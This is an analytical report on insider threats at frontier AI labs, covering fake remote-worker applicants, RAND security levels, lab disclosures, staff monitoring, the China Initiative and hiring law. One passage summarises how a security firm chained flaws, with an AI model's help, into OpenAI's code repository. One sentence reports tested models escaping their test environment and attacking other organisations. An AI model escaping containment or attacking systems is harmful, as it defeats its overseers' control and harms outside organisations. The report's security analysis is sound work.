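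These figures count applications that Endorsed flagged for human review, not confirmed frauds. Estimating the share of applications that are fraudulent requires knowing how often the software flags honest ones. If it catches 95 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest applications, a flag rate of 47 per cent means that about 48 per cent of applications are fraudulent. If it instead wrongly flags 40 per cent of honest applications, the same flag rate means that about 13 per cent are fraudulent.

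The figure for 2024 makes such a high error rate less plausible. The software flagged only 11 per cent of all applications that year, so it is unlikely to have flagged much more than 11 per cent of the honest ones. With that error rate, about 43 per cent of recent applications would be fraudulent. This estimate assumes that neither the software nor the honest applicants have changed. Many honest people now use AI tools to match their CVs to adverts and apply in bulk, which may look like the North Korean method. Endorsed may also have added new patterns to its software or gained customers with worse fraud problems.

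The traits of the flagged applications are another reason for caution, because many real engineers share them. In just over a quarter, the applicant claimed to be from Texas. The most common universities were the University of North Texas and the University of Texas at Austin, and the most common past employers were Amazon, Google and Meta. Popular first names included Michael, David, Kevin and Sai, which is a common Indian name. David Head, Endorsed's chief executive, said that one or even several of these traits should never make an applicant suspicious on their own, and that the risk comes from wider inconsistencies.

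The true share could still be large, because a few operatives can send a great many applications. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of how many people are involved or get hired. It is also weak evidence about frontier labs. A research job in a lab's San Francisco office is probably much nearer the first row of the table than the last, while a remote developer's job at one of its suppliers could be far down the table.

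### Which insiders the checks could stop

The checks differ most in how they deal with a false identity.

| Check | Placed insider, false identity | Placed insider, real identity | Recruited insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and liveness | Often, unless a helper lends a face or the forgery is good | No | No |
| Online history | Often, if the accounts are new | Sometimes, if it reveals an undeclared role | Only if the lab repeats it after hiring |
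| References called independently | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Live technical interview | Sometimes | No, if the person is qualified | No |
| Insulting Kim Jong Un | Some North Koreans | No | No |
| Meeting in person | Usually | No | No |
| Laptop's delivery address | Often, if the farm is elsewhere | No | No |
| Limited access at first | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage until the limits end | Little, since recruitment usually comes later |

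Ding would probably have passed every one of these checks when Google hired him in 2019. The checks are most useful for a lab's remote support and software jobs. For research jobs, where the more likely danger is a qualified person with a genuine CV, the lab depends much more on what it does after hiring.

### RAND's staff measures at each security level

RAND's two reports, on model weights and on training methods, recommend staff measures for each security level. Each level includes everything below it.

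| Level | To protect weights | Added to protect training methods |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Basic security training for new staff | No new staff measures |
| SL2 | Regular training, with drills such as fake phishing emails | Formal exit procedures, training about theft of ideas, protection for whistleblowers |
| SL3 | Background checks for all staff, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems | Screening of new hires in relevant roles, software that flags unusual behaviour, random spot checks |
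| SL4 | A programme equal to the US government's insider-threat policy, stricter monitoring of people with direct access to weights, occasional integrity tests | Reporting of relationships, approval for foreign travel, compulsory holidays and job rotation, remote work only from approved offices |
| SL5 | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior and sensitive staff | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent, no remote work on sensitive methods, possible housing on site |

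Background checks start at SL3, and a lab that worries about fake remote workers would need to add its own identity check. The screening every six months is more promising against recruited insiders, because it might reveal a new debt or a second company. A lab also has to rely on colleagues to notice problems. RAND cites a US defence study which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make concerns easy to report, though in most cases there was no record of anyone noticing anything.

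The SL4 measures address several of the problems in the cases at Google and OpenAI. A rule on foreign travel would have given Google a reason to ask about Ding's five months in China, and a rule on relationships would have covered Alfozan's contacts with the Saudi royal family. Both rules depend on the employee telling the truth, but compulsory holidays and job rotation don't, because a colleague who takes over the work for a few weeks may notice something wrong. Restricting remote work to approved offices would make laptop farms in people's homes useless.

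RAND models its SL4 requirements for direct access to weights on the programme that the United States uses to judge the reliability of people who handle nuclear weapons. RAND is less sure about integrity tests, saying that it is unclear how well they predict misconduct but that some forms have deterred it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the security-cleared staff of SL5 would defend against planted operatives more directly than the SL4 measures do, though still imperfectly. Their version of SL5 would restrict the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single country and would not routinely share them with foreign staff.

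Few labs are likely to be near that level. In her undated talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate, because the labs do not publish their level.

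## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about false applicants and staff screening

Companies must tell investors about the risks they face before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic published its prospectus in late October 2026 and amended it a week later. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Even this brief disclosure is valuable because most public evidence about fake applicants comes from companies that aren't frontier labs.

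*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes that sentence and reports a further warning in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Anthropic therefore expects attackers to try both to place insiders and to recruit existing staff.

### One sentence in a prospectus

The sentence gives no number of applicants or country of origin, and it doesn't specify whether Anthropic hired any of them. "Targeted" could describe a mass-produced CV that a recruiter rejected in seconds, or a fake engineer who reached the final interview. "False identities" is more precise because it excludes people who merely exaggerate. It also excludes spies who apply under their own names, whom Anthropic may never have noticed. This is a guess, but North Korean workers are the most likely culprits because they apply in such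 large numbers and Okta had already seen them interviewing more often at AI companies.

Other employers have disclosed much more. Amazon reported nearly 3,900 attempts, and KnowBe4 described its false engineer's first evening almost minute by minute. Anthropic may have good reasons to be brief, since explaining how it spotted impostors would help future impostors avoid detection, and a count would include only those it caught.

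Risk warnings in a prospectus are usually poor evidence that the risks have occurred. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they were warned about. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, a rival in AI.

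But Anthropic wrote that it had already been targeted, and companies can be penalized for misstating whether a risk has already occurred. In October 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the IT company Unisys $4 million for describing cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that hackers had already broken in. A company that invented a past event would also be misleading its investors. Anthropic's statement is therefore good evidence that people with false identities have applied to the company. It is much weaker evidence about whether any were hired, because Anthropic would probably have had to disclose a fake employee who caused serious losses, but not one it caught in the first week.

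Google has made a similar admission less formally. At a security conference in San Francisco in 2025, Iain Mulholland, who runs security engineering at Google Cloud, said the company had seen North Korean IT workers among its own applicants. He was speaking about Google as a whole, not its AI lab. OpenAI's February and June 2025 reports on false applicants concern people who used ChatGPT to apply for jobs elsewhere. In early November 2026, OpenAI was still planning to sell shares, which would require it to publish a list of risks too.

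Anthropic also made a more general admission about security in its October filing. Johnson (2026), in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*, reports that the company had gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and might do so again. Anthropic says it is improving its security. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, told Johnson that Anthropic was moving "pretty much as fast as humanly possible" despite the risks it had listed. It is unclear from the passage whether any of the gaps concern staff.

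### Vetting, closed rooms and former intelligence officers

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The newspaper also reported, citing a person familiar with the company's plans, that Anthropic had recruited from the American intelligence community for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff. Constantin's summary of the article gives no further detail about the vetting, so "strict" could mean a criminal records check for everybody or something closer to the repeated screening that RAND recommends at SL3.

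Anthropic's *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice (UK, EU and CH)* (2025) covers applicants and everyone the company engages, including interns, contractors, consultants and agency workers. It therefore covers many of the people whom suppliers send, but it is about personal data and does not show that Anthropic vets them as thoroughly as its own employees. In the United States, Anthropic lets applicants withhold information it requests but warns that it may be unable to hire them without some of it, a rule an employer needs before it can insist on an identity check.

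OpenAI's reported measures are mostly physical. According to the Financial Times, the company has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different entry rules. The tents began as a rule about discussing projects. In 2025 the same newspaper reported that staff working on the model later released as o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing it in a shared part of the office. OpenAI had also put some rooms behind fingerprint scanners and moved some of its technology onto computers isolated from other networks.

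Separate meeting areas keep candidates away from whiteboards and screens that show current projects. Tents can also limit what a newly hired impostor hears, but they rely partly on staff challenging one another, and people may hesitate to question a friendly colleague.

Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a whole building in Menlo Park. Other employees cannot enter it, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This protects the lab from the rest of Meta's large workforce, but not from someone the lab itself hires.

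The companies have also brought in people with counterintelligence or intelligence experience. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. It has also reportedly hired from the CIA. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), has been on OpenAI's board since 2024. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025. Its members include the former senator Roy Blunt; David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; and Dave Luber, who ran cybersecurity at the NSA. Directors and advisers can persuade a company to spend more on security and put it in touch with government agencies, but they don't screen job applicants.

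*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives a rough measure of how quickly counterintelligence hiring has grown. Revelio Labs, which tracks employment data, counted the new hires, and Reuters compiled the figures.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

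Hiring at both Anthropic and OpenAI grew about 2.4 times in a year, although the 2026 figures cover less than a full year. Both companies were expanding quickly overall, so security staff may not have become a much larger share of the workforce. The counts also show new hires rather than team size, and Revelio has to judge people's roles from outside the companies.

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. At those rates, Anthropic's 33 hires would cost between $6.6 million and $16.5 million a year in salaries, which is very little for a company that sold about $81 billion of shares in November. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on hiring. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk consultancy, told Reuters there are too few experienced people to meet the demand.

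The job titles are another reason for caution. Ma reports that Anthropic was advertising for a threat-intelligence engineer and OpenAI for a security investigator with counterintelligence skills. A threat-intelligence specialist may study hackers who misuse a lab's models and never investigate employees. Revelio's figures show that both labs take spying more seriously than they did two years ago, but not how many people check applicants or monitor staff.

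Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. American officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her, while China denies any espionage. Nvidia's board started an investigation but does not think that anyone compromised company secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that executives need training to recognise manipulation, and that he wants other people to have a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. Insider-risk teams normally report to executives, so a lab would need to give its team a route to the board.

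### Years of warnings at OpenAI

In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI staff had been complaining about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. AsiaOne republished the investigation as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Employees took their worries to senior leaders and the board, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

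The complaints centred on how much any employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, or monorepo, so anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The monorepo was large and confusing, which may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them.

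These arrangements matter more to an attacker who uses the hiring process than almost any check on applicants. If every engineer can read most of the code, a fake remote worker in a minor role has access to far more than the job requires, and so does an honest employee whose laptop a fake recruiter has infected. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting the recorder, used a staff AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who would probably meet Saudi ministers. Ordinary employees could apparently ask that tool about matters far outside their work.

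OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains only part of its code and none of its model weights. OpenAI and one of the five sources say the company has restricted access to sensitive research. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and described its recent actions as evidence that the programme works.

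The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had loose controls for years and has since tightened them. Reuters' sources are anonymous and may include people who lost arguments inside the company, but there are five of them, and OpenAI did not deny that most of its code had been in one place. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in looking secure before a share sale.

An outside test supports the complaints about access. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how the security start-up Hacktron got into OpenAI's monorepo in less than 72 hours, starting from a flaw in the company's public community forum. Its researchers used Anthropic's Claude to help combine two serious flaws, which gave them control of employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected their account to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the researchers used that connection to reach the code.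 They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go. They believed that similar connections could have led to Slack messages and emails.

Hacktron didn't need a job at OpenAI or a stolen laptop. A fake recruiter who gets an employee's login might be able to take the same final steps as Hacktron.

OpenAI had begun to respond before anybody found the recorder. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of the sources. On 2 November OpenAI announced a security sprint with outside researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) says they are from Cathedral Systems and will work with OpenAI's teams and models. Outside experts can find weaknesses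 that staff have stopped noticing, but those with access become insiders, so OpenAI needs to vet them too.

The company's priorities may be harder to change. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives about poor security in the testing of new models, and that the executives put the release date first. Some of those models later escaped from their test environment and attacked other organisations. That case was about containing AI systems, not screening staff, but a lab that won't delay a release because of a security warning also seems unlikely to delay hiring someone because of one.

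Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded from Alfozan's arrest that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. The Reuters and Hacktron accounts are better evidence for this than the arrest, since OpenAI had already barred Alfozan from the room where staff found the recorder.

### Assessments against RAND's scale

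In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. Mehta (2026) summarises the article in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* but does not say who made the assessments, when, or on what evidence. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, is the only named person to rate them. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

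The difference between "at" and "below" is especially important for hiring, because RAND's scale accounts for insiders only from SL3 up. Rosen's wording suggests that the companies have some of the SL3 measures and lack others, but Mehta does not report which ones, so a missing measure could be a control on computer chips or a check on new staff.

Rosen's view fits Lisa Thiergart's estimate for frontier labs in general, but neither published a scorecard for each lab, so their agreement is only moderate evidence. Anthropic's own admission is better evidence, because the company had little to gain by understating its security in public. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

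Anthropic has told investors that impostors apply for its jobs, and has admitted elsewhere that a sophisticated insider could defeat its defences. The two statements probably concern different people, because a typical fake remote worker is much less capable than a trained, state-backed agent.

Rosen recommends isolating the labs' systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see, and acknowledges that these measures could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", about two months after the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the labs. For recruitment, the most useful item would be a list of the front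 companies and false identities that intelligence agencies already know about.

### What closer monitoring does to staff

Restricting access annoys people, but monitoring is more personal because it treats every employee as a possible thief. Most research on monitoring concerns employers who use it to track performance. In 2023 Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers and found that electronic monitoring did not improve performance and slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less intrusive. A lab monitors staff to prevent theft, so it may accept some stress even if performance does not improve.

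Monitoring may also encourage some of the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Chase Thiel and colleagues told half of a group of 200 American workers that they were under surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat on a task. The monitored workers cheated more, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. Cheating on a short task is very different from selling model weights, and the experiment cannot show how a well-paid researcher would react over several years. The result is still a reason for labs to focus monitoring on their most sensitive systems and explain it to staff.

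In the UK and the EU, an employer needs a lawful basis for monitoring its staff and must normally tell them about it, which is one reason Anthropic has a separate privacy notice for those countries. The law still allows monitoring for security, but a lab with offices in San Francisco and London may have to give its British staff more notice than its American staff.

The hardest problem is telling an employee who steals secrets from one who exposes wrongdoing, because both may copy documents they do not need for their work and contact someone outside the company. An investigator who sees only the copying can't tell which it is, and a company embarrassed by a leak has a motive not to try to distinguish them. Leak investigations are common in the industry. Meta dismissed about 20 employees in early 2025 for sharing confidential information externally, and said it expected to dismiss more.

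Security warnings and leak investigations can overlap, as they did when OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He had earlier written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign governments was badly inadequate, and had shared it with members of the board. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company gave him a formal warning over the memo. By his account, the alleged leak was a document on safety planning that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment, after removing sensitive details. He also said that the company had cited the memo as a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it.

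An outsider cannot settle that dispute, but the memo's complaint was much the same as that of the five people who spoke to Reuters. An employee who believed his account would hesitate to write a similar memo. A lab that wants employees to report a suspicious newcomer or an odd message from a recruiter needs them to feel safe bringing bad news.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from those terms. Two months later whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could also deter staff from talking to regulators. Such agreements would not stop a spy, who doesn't intend to keep them.

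RAND advises labs to protect whistleblowers, and California has made part of this compulsory. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and forbids retaliation. The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job includes managing the most serious safety risks, and only applies to reports about catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. It might not cover an engineer who suspects that a new colleague is not who they claim to be, or that too many people can read the code. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights against theft by insiders or outsiders.

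## The China Initiative and the cost of suspecting foreign researchers

Neither Linwei Ding nor Abdulrahman Alfozan was an American citizen, and Alfozan's arrest has renewed calls for labs to scrutinise foreign staff more closely. The United States has already subjected university scientists to similar scrutiny under the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to find and prosecute people who stole technology and secrets for China's benefit. Several research teams have since measured its effect on scientists of Chinese origin. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of vetting at a frontier lab, so this evidence applies to labs only by analogy.

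### From spies to paperwork

At the launch, the department said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Around 60 per cent of trade secret cases had some link to China, according to WorldECR (2022), a publication on export controls. These figures are good reasons to investigate China's intelligence services, but they are weak evidence that a particular scientist with Chinese colleagues is a spy, because many honest people have such links.

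In 2020 the department also directed all 94 of its district offices to bring prosecutions for Chinese espionage or theft, with no apparent reason to think that such crimes were happening in every district, according to *Testimony of John C. Yang* (Yang, 2026). Yang runs a civil rights group, Asian Americans Advancing Justice, and submitted the testimony to Congress in June. A prosecutor who has to bring a case and cannot find a spy may instead charge a scientist over an error on a form. Many of the academics charged had allegedly failed to tell their university or a funding agency about a post or grant in China.

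MIT Technology Review had counted 77 China Initiative cases by December 2021. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that prosecutors later used against Ding. Some of the others concerned hacking, smuggling and illegal exports, so Yang goes too far in calling the vast majority of them paperwork cases. The magazine also found that only about a quarter of the people and institutions charged had been convicted, although some of the rest were still awaiting trial or were in China, out of prosecutors' reach.

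Prosecutors did worst in cases against academics. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by the advocacy group APA Justice, lists 24 academics and government scientists, nine of whom had won an acquittal or dismissal by late 2021. Law360's *'Overheated'* found that more of the academic cases had ended in dismissals than in convictions. It also describes a group of prosecutions that the Justice Department abruptly dropped in July 2021, after documents revealed that some FBI staff doubted whether the scientists had broken the law.

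The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Agents arrested Chen in January 2021, and his research group broke up. A year later prosecutors concluded they could not prove their accusations, as Will Thomas reported for the American Institute of Physics, and a judge dismissed all the charges. The case against Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, lasted much longer. A jury convicted Tao on four counts in April 2022, and the trial judge threw out three of them. An appeals court reversed the remaining conviction in July 2024, according to ABC News' *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher*.

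The department also had strong cases. In December 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to investigators about a paid role in a Chinese talent programme. A month earlier another jury had convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Xu had invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a paid talk at a Chinese university and then asked for details of jet engine designs. But Belgian police had arrested him seven months before the initiative began, so the initiative deserves little credit for catching him.

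Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the programme on 23 February 2022. He said in his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), that real security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping cases under China's name had created a "harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to people with ties to that country. He also worried that the research prosecutions were frightening scientists and that the loss of trust would alienate the communities Chinese agents targeted. The worry about trust also applies to labs, which need staff to report suspicious approaches. Olsen replaced the initiative with a strategy covering several hostile states and put academic cases under closer supervision.

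### Fear, departures and research output

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of that 45 per cent feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms.

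These numbers are probably too high. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey was for an organisation founded in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the likely biases would exaggerate the harm. Hostility towards Asian Americans had also risen during the pandemic, and nearly as many respondents blamed their fear on anti-Asian violence (65 per cent) as on government investigations (67 per cent). Some of those who thought about leaving will probably stay, and 89 per cent of respondents still wanted to contribute to American science.

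To measure actual departures, the same team traced scientists' addresses across more than 2.3 million papers. The number moving from the United States to China each year was three to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, and in most fields five to six times the 2005–2010 level by 2021. The growth sped up after the initiative started, but it had begun long before, as China spent more on research. At least 1,400 ethnic Chinese scientists switched from American to Chinese institutions in 2021 (Lo, *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*), a very small share of all those working in the United States.

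*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied a parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which began asking universities in 2018 about undisclosed foreign funding. The campaign involved at least 214 scientists, but its effects seem to have spread much further. The study compared 35,140 life scientists who had previously published with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018 the first group's publications fell by about 2 per cent relative to the second group's, and citations to their work fell by about 10 per cent. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, so covid is unlikely to explain all of it.

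Government policy may not have been the main cause. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses scientists' online CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others before and after 2016, when US-China relations began to deteriorate. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who did enter became 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 per cent less productive.

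Many of these changes began before 2018. They also affected Chinese Americans and people with no professional ties to China, whom investigators had little reason to pursue. Flynn and colleagues therefore attribute the changes more to a general sense of hostility than to any single policy. They had to infer ethnicity from names, which introduces errors, but random errors would normally make an effect look smaller.

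The fear may also outlast the policy. Junming Huang, one of Xie's co-authors, told Physics World that attitudes took a year to change after the initiative began and would take longer to recover. Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reports that by June 2026 lawyers and activists were describing a revival of the initiative. Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, reports that the former prosecutor Robert Fisher saw a sharp rise in scrutiny of academics with links to China, but that most investigations had not reached formal charges. Fisher knows the field well, but he is not a neutral source, since he was one of Gang Chen's defence lawyers.

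### How much would carry over to a lab

A private lab can at worst refuse to hire someone, dismiss them or report them to the FBI; it cannot send them to prison. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, who attributed their lost productivity to reduced NIH funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to start joint projects there. Researchers at a private lab don't rely on NIH grants and would not normally share secret work with a Chinese university, so most of the 10 per cent fall in citations probably has no equivalent there.

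People in private companies may react in the opposite way. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and Hong, which found that tensions between the United States and China made highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies work harder. Some may have been afraid of losing their jobs or visas, and employers should not want to rely on that fear.

The effect on recruitment is more likely to carry over. Students who expect hostility may choose another country years before any lab could interview them, and those Flynn and colleagues studied often went to other English-speaking countries. A lab's own vetting would have little influence on that choice. If one lab treats Chinese applicants with suspicion, most of them can join another American lab, and the United States loses nothing. A government rule covering every American lab would leave them no such alternative, so its effects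 might be much closer to those of the China Initiative.

Good pay and powerful computers may persuade many foreign researchers to stay despite the suspicion. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 leading AI researchers who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to China and 3 had gone elsewhere. The period included the China Initiative and the pandemic, so this is strong evidence against a mass departure of established AI researchers.

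But a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models compete with American ones. More recent counts suggest that senior scientists have continued to leave. *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds*, by McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, reports that at least 85 scientists had left American institutions for full-time research jobs in China since the start of 2024, including more than half a dozen AI experts. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports more than a dozen very prominent departures so far this year. Neither count shows what share of Chinese scientists left, or how many left because they felt under suspicion.

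Meanwhile, computer science departments have kept hiring. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counts 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half of whom entered American academia since 2018. The paper takes the shortage of experienced professors among them as a sign that geopolitical tensions drove many away. But a list of current professors cannot show who left, and a fast-growing field would have many newcomers anyway.

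### Who works on AI in the United States

The best figures on where AI researchers come from are based on researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a sample of 675 from 2019 that the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, assembled. Among those working at American institutions, only 31 per cent had earned their first degree in the United States, while 27 per cent had earned it in China, 11 per cent in India and 11 per cent in Europe. By the institute's 2022 survey, China's share of the top researchers at American institutions had risen to 38 per cent, compared with an American share of 37 per cent.

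These figures are several years old and infer nationality from the country of a researcher's first degree, so they count some naturalised Americans as foreign. They also cover both universities and companies. Figures for individual labs are rare. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 of the new researchers it named were immigrants and seven came from China, according to The New York Times. They were a small group of star recruits, so these proportions are probably lower among all staff at a lab.

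China's share of the world's talent is also growing, and more of that talent is staying in China. Chinese-educated researchers rose from 29 per cent of the conference's sampled authors in 2019 to nearly half in 2022, while the share working at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent. China has since introduced a new visa for young technology workers, just as the American government planned a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Chinese Visas to Poach US Tech Talent, House Democrat Warns* (2025). Labs that deter Chinese applicants would therefore be doing so while China is making it easier for young technology workers to work there.

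### What American law allows a lab to ask

American law treats national origin, meaning the country a person or their family comes from, separately from citizenship. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids a lab to reject somebody because of their national origin, whatever visa they hold. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids most discrimination by citizenship status, but it protects only citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and recent permanent residents. A lab can therefore refuse to sponsor any work visas, but it can't sponsor a Canadian engineer and reject an equally good Chinese one for being Chinese.

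Employers may take citizenship into account when a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export controls are the most relevant of these rules for AI labs. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national, even in an office in California, legally counts as exporting it to that person's country and may need a licence. But employers need no licence to show it to "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. An employer would not have needed one for Alfozan, a permanent resident.

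SpaceX's hiring tested how far an employer could rely on this exception. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that from 2018 to 2022 it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to consider them. SpaceX had said that export rules allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. According to the department, only one of the company's more than 10,000 hires in that period was a person with asylum. SpaceX challenged the constitutionality of the department's administrative court, and a federal judge in Texas blocked the case in November 2023. The department dropped it in February 2025, so no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. The export rules still give employers no reason to turn refugees away, though employers may now expect less enforcement if they do.

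The rules on background checks mostly concern procedure. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lab that uses an outside screening firm to get the applicant's written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the lab must show them a copy and give them time to dispute it. California employers can usually ask about criminal convictions only after making a conditional offer. The state also bars most employers from using credit reports in hiring, except for jobs with access to trade secrets, so a lab could probably check a researcher's debts but not those of every employee.

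Private employers can rarely use lie detectors. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans them for screening applicants, with exceptions for a few industries and for tests that federal agencies run on some contractors' staff. An employer may ask an employee to take a lie detector test during an investigation into a specific theft, if it has good reason to suspect that person.

Labs lose little by not using polygraphs. In 2003 the US National Research Council calculated that, in a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees including ten spies, a polygraph programme sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 honest people. Screening for something rare commonly produces many false alarms. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

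British law protects more applicants than American law does. The Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality, so a lab in London that rejects Chinese citizens for their citizenship is discriminating even if they need a visa. But the act permits proportionate steps to safeguard national security, and its wording does not limit this exception to the government. An American lab would need to rely on a specific legal requirement. Britain's standard security clearance is also open to foreign citizens, who normally need to have lived in the country for five years.

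### The case for government clearances

Labs cannot lawfully or practically do everything a government investigator can, which is the main argument for involving the government. In their July 2026 agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues propose that the government could either extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs or carry out some of the same checks, such as looking for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. They want the checks repeated periodically and whenever someone's access changes.

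Government security clearance has advantages that a private background check lacks. Government investigators can look into a person's debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and an applicant who lies to them may face prosecution. Cleared staff could also read classified warnings about the people and front companies targeting their lab. A lab whose staff and offices have clearance can bid for classified contracts and store classified work separately.

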